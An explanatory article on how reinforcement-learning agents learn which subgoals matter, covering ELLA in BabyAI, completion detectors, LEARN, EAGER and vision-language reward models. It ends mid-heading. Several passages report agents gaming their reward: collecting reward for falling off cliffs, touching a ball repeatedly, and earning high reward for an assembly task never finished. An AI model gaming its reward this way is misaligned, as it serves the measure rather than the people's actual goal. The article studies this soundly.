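# Learning during training which subgoals matter for a complex task

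## Sparse rewards, subgoals and what it means for a subgoal to matter

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. This works well when rewards are frequent, but badly when a task is long and the only reward comes at the end, because early in training the program almost never gets that far. A common remedy is to reward useful intermediate steps, but then someone has to specify those steps for every task. Alternatively, the program can start with a list of simple subgoals that might help and learn from its own successes and failures which ones do. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) applies this idea to programs that follow written instructions in a small simulated world. Related methods are now used to train language-model agents.

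### Acting for reward

The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, usually a neural network that takes the state and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

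One attempt at a task, from start to finish or to a time limit, is an episode; papers also call it a trajectory or a rollout. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. An agent that takes 15 steps to reach a reward of 1 has a return of 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so the shorter route has a slightly higher return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, and the agent would not work towards later rewards.

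Often the agent does not observe the full state. In a maze, it may see only what is ahead, and doors in different places can look the same. The usual way to handle this partial observability is to give the policy memory, using a recurrent network that carries a summary of past observations from step to step. Murphy notes that these policies work well in many cases but typically do not plan to gather information, which is a handicap when the agent must first find a key.

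### BabyAI, the test world of the early experiments

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a flat world of square tiles with rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes in six colours. A key unlocks only doors of its own colour. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done. It sees the 7×7 block of tiles in front of it, but not through walls or closed doors. It also receives a typed instruction, such as "put the blue key next to the green ball". Most levels also contain distractors, which are objects irrelevant to the instruction. A built-in program checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction.

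The instructions omit some steps. For example, "Open the green door" leaves out that the door is locked and that a green key is somewhere in the room. Reading the instructions closely therefore won't always reveal the step that matters.

The reward for a success at step t, with a limit of H steps, is 1 − 0.9·t/H, and the reward for a failure is 0. With H = 128, a success at step 20 gets 0.86 and a success at the last step gets 0.10. An agent that carries the right ball across the room but drops it one tile short gets 0, the same as an agent that spins in a corner.

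In 2018, reinforcement learning was slow even for tasks within a single room. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues counted the episodes an agent needed to reach 99% success. Going to a red ball among grey boxes took about 16,000 to 17,000 episodes. With distractors of every kind and colour, the same task took 261,000 to 334,000. Putting one object next to another took 2.2 to 2.7 million, although a hand-written bot does it in about twelve steps on average. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three small changes to the agent's network and improved the efficiency of reinforcement learning by up to a factor of three. Even with that improvement, the agent needs a very large number of episodes to learn such small tasks in rooms without locked doors.

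### Why a locked door stalls learning

A reward is sparse when the agent gets it only if the whole task succeeds. One of the tasks that Mirchandani and colleagues used has two rooms, a locked door between them, and the instruction "open the green door". At the start of training, the agent acts more or less at random. To get any reward, it has to face the green key among the other objects, pick it up, keep hold of it, cross to the door, face it and toggle it. The agent gets no reward if it picks up the blue key instead, or if it picks up the green key and wanders off.

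Suppose an agent playing at random picks up the green key in one episode out of 50, and opens the door in one out of 50 episodes in which it has the key. It would then succeed about once in 2,500 episodes. If picking up the key were also rewarded, the agent would get its first useful signal after about 50 episodes, and once it fetched the key reliably, it would open the door about once in 50 episodes. Rewarding intermediate steps therefore brings the total number of episodes needed closer to the sum of the numbers for each step than to their product.

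Holding the green key is a bottleneck because every success requires it, but the task itself gives no reward for doing so. Mirchandani and colleagues give a household example, in which an agent is rewarded for making coffee only if it has already turned on the coffee maker.

Training stalls because the learning algorithm compares outcomes, and if every episode returns zero, no action has done better than any other. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) describes the same difficulty in systems more recent than the small networks of 2018. Early in training, the estimated advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the average action in that state, is close to zero or mostly noise at most steps. Even when the agent occasionally succeeds, a single reward at the end does not show which earlier actions earned it. *MIRA* addresses the problem by storing subgoals suggested by a language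 model and revising them as the agent gains experience.

Reward shaping adds extra reward to speed up learning, but it is well known that this can teach the wrong behavior. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Designers therefore look for policy invariance, which means the added reward doesn't change which policies are best. Even a bonus with this property can waste a lot of training if it sends the agent to the wrong objects.

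### Strict and loose decompositions

The high-level task is the complex goal the agent is ultimately judged on. A subgoal is a simpler, checkable result that may occur along the way. The system looks for relevant subgoals in a fixed list called the candidate set. The subgoals it assigns to a high-level task are that task's decomposition.

Mirchandani and colleagues use two instructions to distinguish strict from loose decompositions, assuming that every candidate subgoal has the form "go to" some object. "Go to the red ball and then go to the blue ball" has a strict decomposition, because completing two subgoals in order completes the task. "Put the red ball next to the green key" has only a loose one. Going to the red ball supports the task, but the agent must also pick the ball up and put it down, and it has to find those actions by itself because no "go to" subgoal covers them.

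A strict decomposition is easier to work with, because a designer can train a separate skill for each subgoal and chain the skills together. But the candidate set must cover everything the task could require, and Mirchandani and colleagues object that this fails when a task calls for a new action or further exploration. The hand-written bot in BabyAI illustrates the work involved. It uses six kinds of subgoal (open, close, pick up, drop, go next to, explore) and keeps them on a stack, because exploring may require opening a door, which may require finding a key, which may require more exploring. Its designers could write all this because they knew the world completely.

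A loose decomposition requires much less from the designer, but it makes relevance harder to define. With a strict decomposition, one can complete the subgoals and check whether the task is done. When a subgoal only supports the task, one needs a statistic to measure how much it helps.

### Three ways to measure whether a subgoal matters

Fix a task and a subgoal. Let S stand for the episode succeeding and G for the agent reaching the subgoal during it.

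The simplest measure is P(G | S), the share of successful episodes that contained the subgoal. It requires only a record of successes. ELLA uses a strict version of it, roughly keeping only the subgoals that appear in every recorded success of a task.

The success gap, P(S | G) − P(S | not G), is the success rate in episodes that contain the subgoal minus the rate in episodes that do not. Computing it requires a record of failed episodes as well as successful ones.

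The intervention effect is P(S | do G) − P(S | do not G), where "do" means that the experimenter brings the subgoal about, for instance by starting the agent with the key in hand, or prevents it, for instance by taking the key off the grid. The experimenter then counts successes in each case. This effect is the hardest to measure because it requires control over the environment or the agent as well as a log of what happened.

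The following figures are invented for illustration. Imagine 1,000 episodes of the green-door task, all with the same layout, of which 100 succeed.

| Subgoal | Successes that contain it | Success rate with / without it | Intervention effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the green key | 100 of 100 | 40% / 0% | +35 points | necessary |
| Pick up the grey box, which blocks the short way to the door | 60 of 100 | 20% / 6% | +10 points | helpful |
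| Go to the blue ball, which lies beside the door | 80 of 100 | 44% / 2% | 0 | accompanying |
| Go to the purple ball, which lies beside the start | 90 of 100 | 10% / 10% | 0 | accompanying |

Each measure ranks the four subgoals differently. The purple ball ranks high on frequency because the agent bumps into it in nearly every episode, including failures, so its success gap is zero. The blue ball has a success gap of 42 points, slightly larger than the key's, because agents that get as far as the door usually pass the ball. Yet if the experimenter moves the ball next to the starting tile, so that the agent reaches it every time, the success rate doesn't change, which shows that the correlation was spurious. The experimenter has to move the ball rather than the agent, because carrying the agent to the ball would also carry it to the door, which might help regardless of the ball. The grey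 box ranks last on frequency, although moving it helps somewhat.

A subgoal is necessary if preventing it makes success impossible. It is helpful if achieving it raises the success rate while other routes remain open, and it only accompanies success if neither achieving nor preventing it changes the success rate. A necessary subgoal appears in every success, but a subgoal that appears in every success is not always necessary. A rule that keeps only the subgoals common to all successes will also discard helpful ones. If two routes are equally good, it discards the subgoals found on only one of them.

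The success gap can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the layout varies and the grey box completely blocks the door in only some episodes. The agent moves the box mainly when it has to, so the episodes that contain this subgoal are harder and may succeed less often than the rest. They would still all fail if the agent were prevented from moving the box.

The intervention effect also depends on what the agent can already do, so it is not a fixed property of the task. Giving the key to an agent that has not learned to use doors will barely change its success rate, though doing so later in training may raise the rate by 35 points. A subgoal can also be necessary without being worth a bonus. Leaving the starting tile is necessary for nearly everything, but an agent that already does so in every episode learns nothing from being rewarded for it.

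Before the first success, frequency among successes is undefined and the success gap is zero for every subgoal, so a learning system has to start with some assumption. ELLA treats every candidate as relevant until successes indicate otherwise.

### The training loop

A system of this kind measures relevance while it trains the agent. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. A completion detector, a program or model that decides whether the agent has just reached a given subgoal, marks each step at which the agent reached a candidate subgoal. The system compares these marks with how the episodes ended and updates its estimate of relevance. It may keep that estimate in a relevance classifier, a model that takes a high-level task and a subgoal and outputs yes or no for whether the subgoal helps with the task. The system adds a bonus to the task's own reward at steps that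 completed a relevant subgoal, the learning algorithm updates the policy on the total, and the agent plays the next batch. The relevance estimate is learned online, meaning from the episodes the agent produces during training rather than from a ready-made dataset. The policy and the estimate can therefore improve each other, since a better policy succeeds with less wandering, and those successes are cleaner evidence of what the task requires. An error can also reinforce itself. If the system mistakenly gives a bonus for reaching the blue ball, the agent visits the blue ball in more episodes, some of them successes, and the next estimate of relevance comes from those episodes.

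## Detecting that a subgoal has been reached

The training loop depends on the completion detector. If the detector marks "go to the blue ball" as complete in an episode where the agent never went there, the system gives the agent an undeserved bonus and counts the episode as evidence about the blue ball. If the detector misses a real visit, the agent gets no bonus and the system loses the evidence.

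In BabyAI, a few lines of code could check most subgoals, because the simulator records where everything is. A robot's camera image or a phone screenshot comes with no such record, so Mirchandani and colleagues trained ELLA's detector to work from the agent's observations.

### ELLA's termination classifier

ELLA's detector, called the termination classifier, is a neural network that takes one observation and the text of one subgoal, and outputs yes or no for whether the subgoal has been reached. The text changes how strongly each visual feature counts, so the same network can detect a red ball or a grey box. One observation is enough to tell whether "go to the red ball" has been completed, but the network keeps no memory of earlier observations, so it could not do the same for a subgoal such as "visit both rooms".

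The training data come from BabyAI's hand-written bot, which played 15,000 episodes of simple subgoals. The last observation of each episode is a positive example, and a random state from the same episode is a negative one. Pairing each last observation with 35 subgoals it does not satisfy adds about 525,000 negatives. Without these mismatched pairs, the network could do well by predicting success whenever the agent faces any object.

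On a validation set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the detector was 99% accurate. Mirchandani and colleagues then cut the training data to test how much the detector needed, using two-room tasks such as "open the red door and pick up the blue box". The agent learned as well with 2,000 examples as with 15,000, but less well with 500. With 100, the detector's accuracy was 66%, where guessing would give 50%, and the bonuses were so noisy that the agent's learning curve was degenerate. Mirchandani and colleagues list as a limitation that 2,000 labelled examples, which are easy to get from a bot, would be much harder to collect on a real robot.

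### How small error rates add up

ELLA checks every candidate subgoal at every step and credits a subgoal the first time the detector outputs yes. A single wrong yes is therefore enough. Suppose the detector fired wrongly on 1% of steps, independently each time. Over an episode of 128 steps, the chance of at least one false credit for a given subgoal would be

1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72

ELLA's one-room task has 36 candidate subgoals. If the agent reached none of them in a full-length episode, the detector would still mark about 26 as completed. To keep the chance of wrongly marking any given subgoal during the episode below 5%, the detector could make that mistake on only about one step in 2,500.

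Real errors are not independent. Consecutive views look alike, so a detector that mistakes a purple ball for a blue one will probably keep doing so for as long as the agent faces the ball. The same number of wrong steps then falls into fewer episodes, so fewer than 72% of episodes contain a false credit.

The detector's error rate per step has to be measured on the agent's own episodes, because 99% accuracy on a balanced set does not mean a 1% error rate per step. The detector might miss 2% of completions and give no false positives, or give false positives on 2% of the other examples and miss no completions. Most steps in a real episode are also easier than the validation examples, since the agent is often facing bare floor. But the validation examples come from a competent bot, and an untrained agent gets into positions that the bot never does.

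Missed completions add up more slowly, because an agent that has reached the ball often faces it for several steps, and the detector can detect the completion at any of them.

### LEARN, which looks only at actions

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used a system called LEARN that judges the agent's actions without using the screen image. It computes the share of steps on which the agent used each available action, and a network estimates whether those proportions fit an instruction such as "climb down the ladder". This gives a running estimate of whether the agent is following the instruction, but it doesn't detect when the instruction has been completed.

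Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether an agent's actions fit a written instruction in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which has 18 actions. They cut 20 recorded human games into 2,708 three-second clips, paid people to describe them, and kept 6,870 descriptions after filtering. A positive example pairs the actions from a stretch of play with its description. Negative examples use either a description of something else or a random mix of actions. While learning to play, the agent earned extra reward as its actions came to fit the instruction better.

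Over 15 tasks in the game, with 500,000 steps each, agents with LEARN succeeded 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 without it. They learned faster on eleven tasks and slower on one, where the network had failed to link the word "jump" to the right actions.

The rooms in Montezuma's Revenge never change, so a given goal always requires much the same moves, but BabyAI places its objects at random. Six steps forward and one left turn may end at the red ball in one episode and at the blue ball in the next, and LEARN cannot distinguish the two cases. Mirchandani and colleagues retrained LEARN on 15,000 bot episodes as a baseline for ELLA and attributed its weak results partly to this limitation. They also noted that the network was trained on the text of subgoals but then used on the text of high-level tasks.

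Action counts also lose the order of events. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends LEARN with the complete sequence of actions and a stronger language model, and its agents did better than those trained with action counts. The sequence preserves the order of actions but still doesn't show which ball the agent is facing.

### Why false positives do so much damage

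In one of their tasks, Goyal and colleagues added random noise to LEARN's output and found that the agent still learned faster than it did without LEARN. Random noise tends to average out over many episodes. But if a detector fires wrongly every time a particular situation occurs, the agent can learn to bring that situation about.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that turn the agent's behaviour and an instruction into two vectors and measure how closely the vectors' directions match. They compared one such detector, Pixl2R, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which uses no instructions. They tested both on Montezuma's Revenge, a navigation task in Minigrid (the grid world on which BabyAI is built) and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game.

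| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Detector | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrected detector | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected detector and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three, the agent did worse with the detector's reward than with no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs. Huang and colleagues trace this to the similarity measure, which gives high scores to wrong behaviour that resembles the right one. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are nearly the same sentence. Scores also stayed high when the researchers reversed the recording, negated the instruction, cut off half the behaviour or swapped the order of two steps.

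To separate the two kinds of error, they started with a perfect detector and damaged it in two ways. One version failed to reward some of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-time bonus of 0.1 at a percentage of the places on the map. The false bonuses did more harm. This supports their hypothesis, though the two kinds of damage are hard to compare, since 10% of a map contains many more places than 10% of a short list of subgoals.

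Their correction gives a reward only once per instruction and only above a strict threshold, and it gives less for instructions that the detector accepts very often. ELLA also rewards each subgoal at most once per episode. The correction tripled the detector's score in Minigrid, but combining the corrected detector with the exploration bonus barely beat the bonus alone there and scored well below it in Crafter. The detector clearly improved on the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge.

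Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, give a simple derivation of how detector errors affect learning. Let p be the agent's chance of success, ρ the chance that the detector accepts a success (its recall) and α the chance that it accepts a failure. The expected reward is

pρ + (1 − p)α = α + (ρ − α)p

The average push towards success is therefore proportional to ρ − α. A detector that accepts failures as readily as successes gives no push at all. The share of accepted episodes that really are successes, called precision, is

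pρ / (pρ + (1 − p)α)

and it is low when successes are rare. Take an agent that succeeds 2% of the time and a detector with ρ = 0.9 and α = 0.05. Its precision is 27%, so nearly three out of four rewarded episodes are failures. A stricter detector with ρ = 0.8 and α = 0.01 has a precision of 62%.

Li and colleagues conclude that once recall is high enough, trading some of it for precision is worthwhile. The formula supports this only in part. In the example, ρ − α falls from 0.85 to 0.79, so the stricter detector gives a cleaner but slightly weaker learning signal on average. A stronger reason to avoid false positives is that a real detector accepts certain failures nearly every time, and training makes those failures more common. The model omits this effect because it treats all failures alike. A missed subgoal does less harm when the task has its own reward, because the agent still has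 a reason to reach the subgoal.

There is now direct evidence of this in robot training, where a general-purpose model often supplies the only reward. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the model marked the task as complete before the robot had finished, and the trained agent collected high reward without ever completing it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same pattern with GPT-5 and Gemini supplying the reward. Typical errors were missing a brief event, misjudging an object that was partly out of view, and giving credit for being close to or lined up with the target.

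### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so one can ask it whether the robot has closed the drawer. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) fine-tuned a model called Flamingo on human labels to answer such questions. It outperformed purpose-built detectors on unfamiliar instructions and scenes. This approach avoids much of the labelling that ELLA requires, because one model can check subgoals for which nobody has collected examples.

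The reliability of the answers depends heavily on how visible the outcome is. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. Models did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, none scored above 0.60. In unclear cases, models more often mistook failure for success than the reverse, which is the more harmful error for training. Cropping the image to the part that shows whether the attempt succeeded raised the best model's score by about two points.

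Newer models seem considerably better. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 on the part of FailBench drawn from ArmnetBench, a set of recordings from low-cost robot arms. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on other ArmnetBench recordings and measured 93.3%, using only four frames per attempt. The samples differ, so the newer model may not account for the whole gap.

Chen also trained an open model, RoboJev, on 52,598 episodes. It reached 95.2% on the familiar type of robot but 78.2% on robots and laboratories it had not seen, slightly below its base model's 79.4%. Navasardyan and colleagues also found that specialised detectors did worse than their base models, in all five cases where they could compare the two. A detector's accuracy on the data it was built for is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on other data.

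The negative examples may be part of the problem. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so RoboJev's training set, much like ELLA's, includes successful recordings cut short and recordings paired with the wrong instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) produced 54,135 examples in these two ways. BabyAI's labels are clean because an episode ends as soon as the bot succeeds, but Chen warns that a real recording that has been cut short may already satisfy a short instruction.

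In three simulated robot tasks, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models tended to produce more successful agents (a correlation of 0.83). They also found that agents learned faster from a model that scored progress from 1 to 5 than from one that gave only a yes or no for the whole task. This is some support for using subgoals, since marking each subgoal as reached or not gives a coarse progress score.

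Cost is another constraint. RoboJev's computing costs about $0.19 per 1,000 judgements. At that price, checking 36 subgoals at each of 128 steps would cost about $0.88 per episode, and BabyAI agents often needed hundreds of thousands of episodes.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, reduce the number of questions put to the vision-language model to at most one per episode. A small network compares each camera frame with pictures of the finished task, made by a video generator trained on three to five demonstrations. If no frame comes close, the episode gets no success reward. Otherwise, the system sends the closest frame to GPT-5.5, along with the starting view and a picture of the finished task. On a tap-closing task, the reference pictures raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 42% to 100%. The choice of frame also affected accuracy. GPT-5.5 recognised every success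 when the robot arm was close to where a demonstrator's would be, but only 20% when it was far away. With this detector and an added exploration bonus, agents beat those trained with five other vision-language reward models on all 12 simulated tasks. Because the method gives one verdict for the whole episode, applying it to a list of subgoals would require reference pictures and a question for each subgoal.

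Other systems do check subgoals one at a time. In *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (2025), a model proposes subgoals from the first image and judges which are complete, and a Bayesian filter tracks them over time. Such a filter updates a probability with each new observation, so one misjudged frame need not cause a subgoal to be credited. The filter cannot recover a subgoal that the model failed to propose. The model missed one when an apple overlapped a bowl in the first image and it treated them as one object.

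Li and colleagues' system, OS-Themis, evaluates episodes in which an agent operates a phone or computer. One model picks out the steps that matter and describes what each should achieve, and another checks each step against that description using the screenshots before and after it. Two more models look for gaps and decide whether the whole task succeeded. On 1,409 recorded episodes, with a large open model in all four roles, precision was 92.8% and recall was 82.3%. Without the written descriptions, the checker became too lenient, and precision fell to 84.6% while recall rose to 90.0%.

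Li and colleagues also tried leaving out the final decision and counting an episode as a success only if every selected step passed its check. Recall fell to 5.0%. Agents often get a step wrong and still finish the task, so this rule rejects nearly all real successes.

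## Learning relevance from successful episodes

ELLA uses a similarly strict rule to learn which subgoals are relevant. It keeps a subgoal on a task's list only if the completion detector marked that subgoal in every recorded success, except when this would leave the list empty. ELLA trains a small neural network, the relevance classifier, on these lists, and the classifier's output determines which subgoals earn a bonus.

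### The lists and the classifier

ELLA stores one list of subgoals for each instruction. At the start, every list contains the whole candidate set. After a successful episode, ELLA collects the subgoals that the detector marked and compares them with the stored list. If L is the stored list and N is the new one, the update is

L ← L ∩ N, if the two lists share at least one subgoal
L ← N, if they share none

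Failed episodes change nothing.

For the instruction "open the green door", for example, there are 36 candidate subgoals of the form "pick up" some object. In the first successful episode, the agent picks up a grey ball, puts it down, picks up the green key and opens the door. This leaves two candidates, the grey ball and the green key. In the second, the agent picks up a blue key before the green one. Only the green key was picked up in both episodes, so picking it up is the only subgoal left.

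The classifier is a Siamese network: it encodes the texts of the high-level task and the subgoal with the same weights and compares the results. Before the agent starts to learn, Mirchandani and colleagues pair 100 random instructions with every candidate subgoal, label all the pairs relevant, and train the classifier on them for 20 passes. The classifier therefore starts out predicting that every subgoal is relevant.

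After every 50 policy updates, ELLA draws a balanced sample of relevant and irrelevant pairs from the lists and takes three gradient steps, which are small adjustments to the classifier's weights. The sample must be balanced because relevant pairs are rare. If two of 36 candidates are relevant, a classifier that always outputs no is right 94% of the time. Each policy update uses 2,560 steps of play, so the classifier gets only three gradient steps for every 128,000 steps of play.

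The classifier can generalize to instructions that the agent has never completed, whereas each list holds evidence about only one instruction. One BabyAI level, PutNext-Room, has 306 instructions, one for each ordered pair of its 18 kinds of object. Suppose the lists for a few dozen of them have shrunk to "go to" the two objects that the instruction names. The classifier can then output the right subgoals for "put the purple box next to the grey key" before the agent has ever completed that task. It can also correct a list that has lost a subgoal by accident, because the lists for similar instructions may still lead it to output yes for that subgoal.

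### How fast the lists shrink

Suppose that eight irrelevant subgoals each turn up by chance in 40% of successes, independently of one another. After n successes, the expected number still on the list is

8 × 0.4ⁿ

This falls from 3.2 after one success to 0.5 after three and 0.08 after five, so a few successes are enough to remove accidents from the list.

The result depends heavily on the 40%. At 80%, 2.6 of the eight subgoals would still be on the list after five successes. ELLA starts by rewarding every subgoal, which encourages the agent to visit objects it does not need, so early successes will contain more of these visits than later ones. BabyAI's random layouts lower the percentage, because a ball in the agent's path in one episode can be in a far corner in the next. In a fixed layout, the agent might pass the same ball in every success, and the rule never removes a subgoal that appears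 in every success.

The rule also deletes relevant subgoals, and the risk grows with each additional success. If the detector marks a relevant subgoal in 95% of successes, the subgoal has a 0.95⁵ = 0.77 chance of surviving five intersections and a 0.36 chance of surviving 20. At a 99% detection rate, its chance of surviving 69 intersections is about 0.5. The 95% is an assumption, and the true figure in BabyAI may well be higher, because the detector usually gets several chances to detect a completion.

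A deleted subgoal can return only if the list empties, and even then the new list may lack another correct subgoal. Suppose the list for "put the red ball next to the green key" has shrunk to the two correct subgoals, going to the ball and going to the key. If the detector misses the ball in one successful episode, only the key remains, and the ball stays off the list as long as the detector marks the key in every success. When the detector misses the key in a later success, that episode's subgoals have nothing in common with the list, so ELLA stores them as the new list. They probably include the ball, but they do not include the key.

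Helpful subgoals are the most likely to be dropped from the list. In the earlier invented example of the green door, moving the grey box helped and appeared in 60% of successes, while the blue and purple balls merely accompanied success and appeared in 80% and 90%. After ten successes, the chance of still being on the list is 0.6% for the box, 11% for the blue ball and 35% for the purple ball.

### Results on six levels

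In 2021, Mirchandani and colleagues tested ELLA on six BabyAI levels against LEARN and plain PPO, which is the same agent without any added reward. They trained each method with three random seeds.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard training algorithm for such agents, and ELLA uses it. After each batch of play, PPO estimates the advantage of every action the agent took and makes the better ones more likely. Because the batch comes from the old policy, it is a poor guide to how a very different policy would perform, so PPO limits each change. As Nourzad and Joe-Wong explain, it tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, which in ELLA runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 10%, raising that probability above 12% brings no further benefit until PPO collects a new batch.

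| Level | Example of an instruction | Instructions | Candidate subgoals | ELLA against plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutNext-Room | put the blue key next to the yellow ball | 306 | 36 (go to) | faster |
| PutNext-Maze | put the yellow ball next to a purple key | 1,440 | 42 (go to) | faster |
| Unlock-Maze | open the green door | 6 | 36 (pick up) | faster |
| Open-and-Pick-Maze | open the yellow door and pick up the grey ball | 216 | 48 (open, go to) | faster |
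| Combo-Maze | pick up the green ball | 1,266 | 42 (go to) | no gain |
| Sequence-Maze | put the yellow ball next to a purple key before you open the grey door | over 1 million | 42 (go to) | marginal gain |

ELLA learned faster on the four levels that have a modest number of instructions but require the agent to do several things before it earns any reward. Combo-Maze mixes different kinds of instructions, and many, like the example in the table, require little more than reaching one object. ELLA probably brought no gain there because the agent earns the task's own reward on such instructions often enough to learn without a bonus.

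The column of candidates also shows how much the designers had already decided. In Unlock-Maze, they offered ELLA only "pick up" subgoals, so it had to learn which object to pick up, always the key of the door's colour, but not that opening a locked door involves picking something up.

Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues (2022), in *EAGER*, reran ELLA's published code with four seeds as a baseline for their own method. On Unlock-Maze, the average reward at the end of training was 0.8765 with ELLA and 0.8747 with plain PPO. Plain PPO also learns to open the door, so any advantage of ELLA on this level is in how soon the agent learns to do it.

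### Replacing the classifier with the right answers

To measure how much performance ELLA loses by using a learned classifier, Mirchandani and colleagues replaced the classifier with an oracle, a program that supplies the true relevance of each subgoal. For the first 2.5 million steps, equivalent to about 20 rounds of classifier training in ELLA, the oracle version rewarded every subgoal, as ELLA does at the start. They kept this phase because it helped in practice, and it encourages the agent to complete simple subgoals of any kind before only relevant ones earn a bonus.

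The oracle version did slightly better than ELLA on three of the four levels tested (Unlock-Maze, PutNext-Room and Open-and-Pick-Maze) and about the same on the fourth, Sequence-Maze. A perfect classifier would therefore add little on the first three levels, despite the ways the lists can go wrong. It probably helps that these levels have random layouts and few enough instructions for the agent to succeed at each one many times.

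The result on Sequence-Maze is harder to interpret. If learning relevance had been the main obstacle, the oracle should have removed it, but it did not, at least within the experiment's roughly 50 million steps.

### Adding curiosity

Mirchandani and colleagues also combined ELLA with RIDE, a method that Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel published in 2020. RIDE ignores the instruction and rewards the agent for changing its surroundings. It trains one network to predict the next state from the current state and the action, and another to infer the action from two successive states. Both work on a compressed representation of the state, and this training leads the representation to keep mainly what the agent can affect. If φ(s) is the representation of state s, the added reward is

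λ_R · ‖φ(s_(t+1)) − φ(s_t)‖

where λ_R sets the size of the reward and the bars denote the distance between the two representations. Opening a door changes the representation a lot, and bumping into a wall hardly changes it.

ELLA and RIDE each sped up learning on Sequence-Maze, and adding their rewards together sped it up further. On Unlock-Maze, the combination was not significantly better than either method alone, and Mirchandani and colleagues saw similar results on PutNext-Room. They had to tune the sizes of the two rewards by trial and error, because ELLA's rule for setting its bonus size assumes that the rest of the reward is sparse.

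Carta and colleagues got a similar result when they added RIDE to their own method. Performance improved on Unlock-Maze but fell on both PutNext levels. Curiosity rewards can help an agent explore when it almost never succeeds, but they also reward it for moving objects unrelated to the instruction.

### Why Sequence-Maze is so hard

A Sequence-Maze instruction joins two simpler ones with "before" or "after". This multiplies the number of instructions, and ELLA keeps a separate list for each instruction.

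If the agent's first 100,000 successes were spread evenly over the 1,440 instructions of PutNext-Maze, each instruction would have about 69. Sequence-Maze has over 1.5 million instructions, according to Carta and colleagues, so each would have an average of only 0.07 successes. About 97,000 instructions would have at least one success, and only about 3,200 would have two or more. Nearly all the updated lists would therefore come from a single episode and contain everything the agent happened to do in it. With the figures used above, each of these lists would contain the relevant subgoals plus 3.2 irrelevant ones.

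In principle, the classifier could still learn from such lists, because "go to the yellow ball" would be on nearly every list whose instruction mentions a yellow ball, while the accidental subgoals would vary from list to list. But the other 1.4 million instructions would still have their starting lists, on which every candidate counts as relevant. If ELLA draws its training pairs from all the lists, as the published algorithm suggests, about 99% of the pairs labelled relevant would come from these starting lists and provide no evidence of which subgoals matter.

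Carta and colleagues compared their method, EAGER, with ELLA, training for much longer than Mirchandani and colleagues had, and looked at which instructions the agents could carry out. About half of the instructions in Sequence-Maze contain no "put next to" part, 40% contain one and 10% contain two. ELLA was ahead for the first 150 million steps. EAGER then overtook it, and between 350 and 650 million steps the two succeeded at almost the same instructions, mostly those without "put next to". After that, EAGER improved on the harder instructions and ELLA lagged behind.

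Carta and colleagues' explanation is that ELLA has to learn how to break up the harder instructions from its own successes at them, which it lacks. EAGER does not have to learn relevance, because it gets intermediate goals from each new instruction before the agent has ever completed it. It hides one noun or adjective of the instruction at a time to make questions such as "put the *blank* ball next to the blue box". A second network, trained beforehand on successful episodes from BabyAI's bot, predicts the missing word from what the agent has done so far. The agent earns a bonus for each correct answer, in proportion to the network's confidence.

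This account and the oracle result concern different stages of training, so they need not conflict. In the first 50 million steps, the agent was probably too weak to complete the long instructions even with the right bonuses. Identifying the relevant subgoals may have become the obstacle only hundreds of millions of steps later, when the agent could nearly complete the instructions. Running the oracle for 650 million steps or more would settle the question. Carta and colleagues inferred their explanation from the learning curves of four runs, and ELLA and EAGER differ in other ways besides how they choose intermediate goals.

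EAGER takes its goals from the words of an instruction, so it can miss steps the instruction doesn't mention. From "Open the green door", it generates one question about the colour and one about the door, but none about the key. EAGER still ended slightly ahead of ELLA on Unlock-Maze, with an average reward of 0.8903 against 0.8765. Carta and colleagues report a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹ for this difference, but four runs per method are too few to support such a small value. If the reported standard deviations are between runs, and each run counts as one observation, the p-value is about 0.09.

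### Keeping a degree of belief

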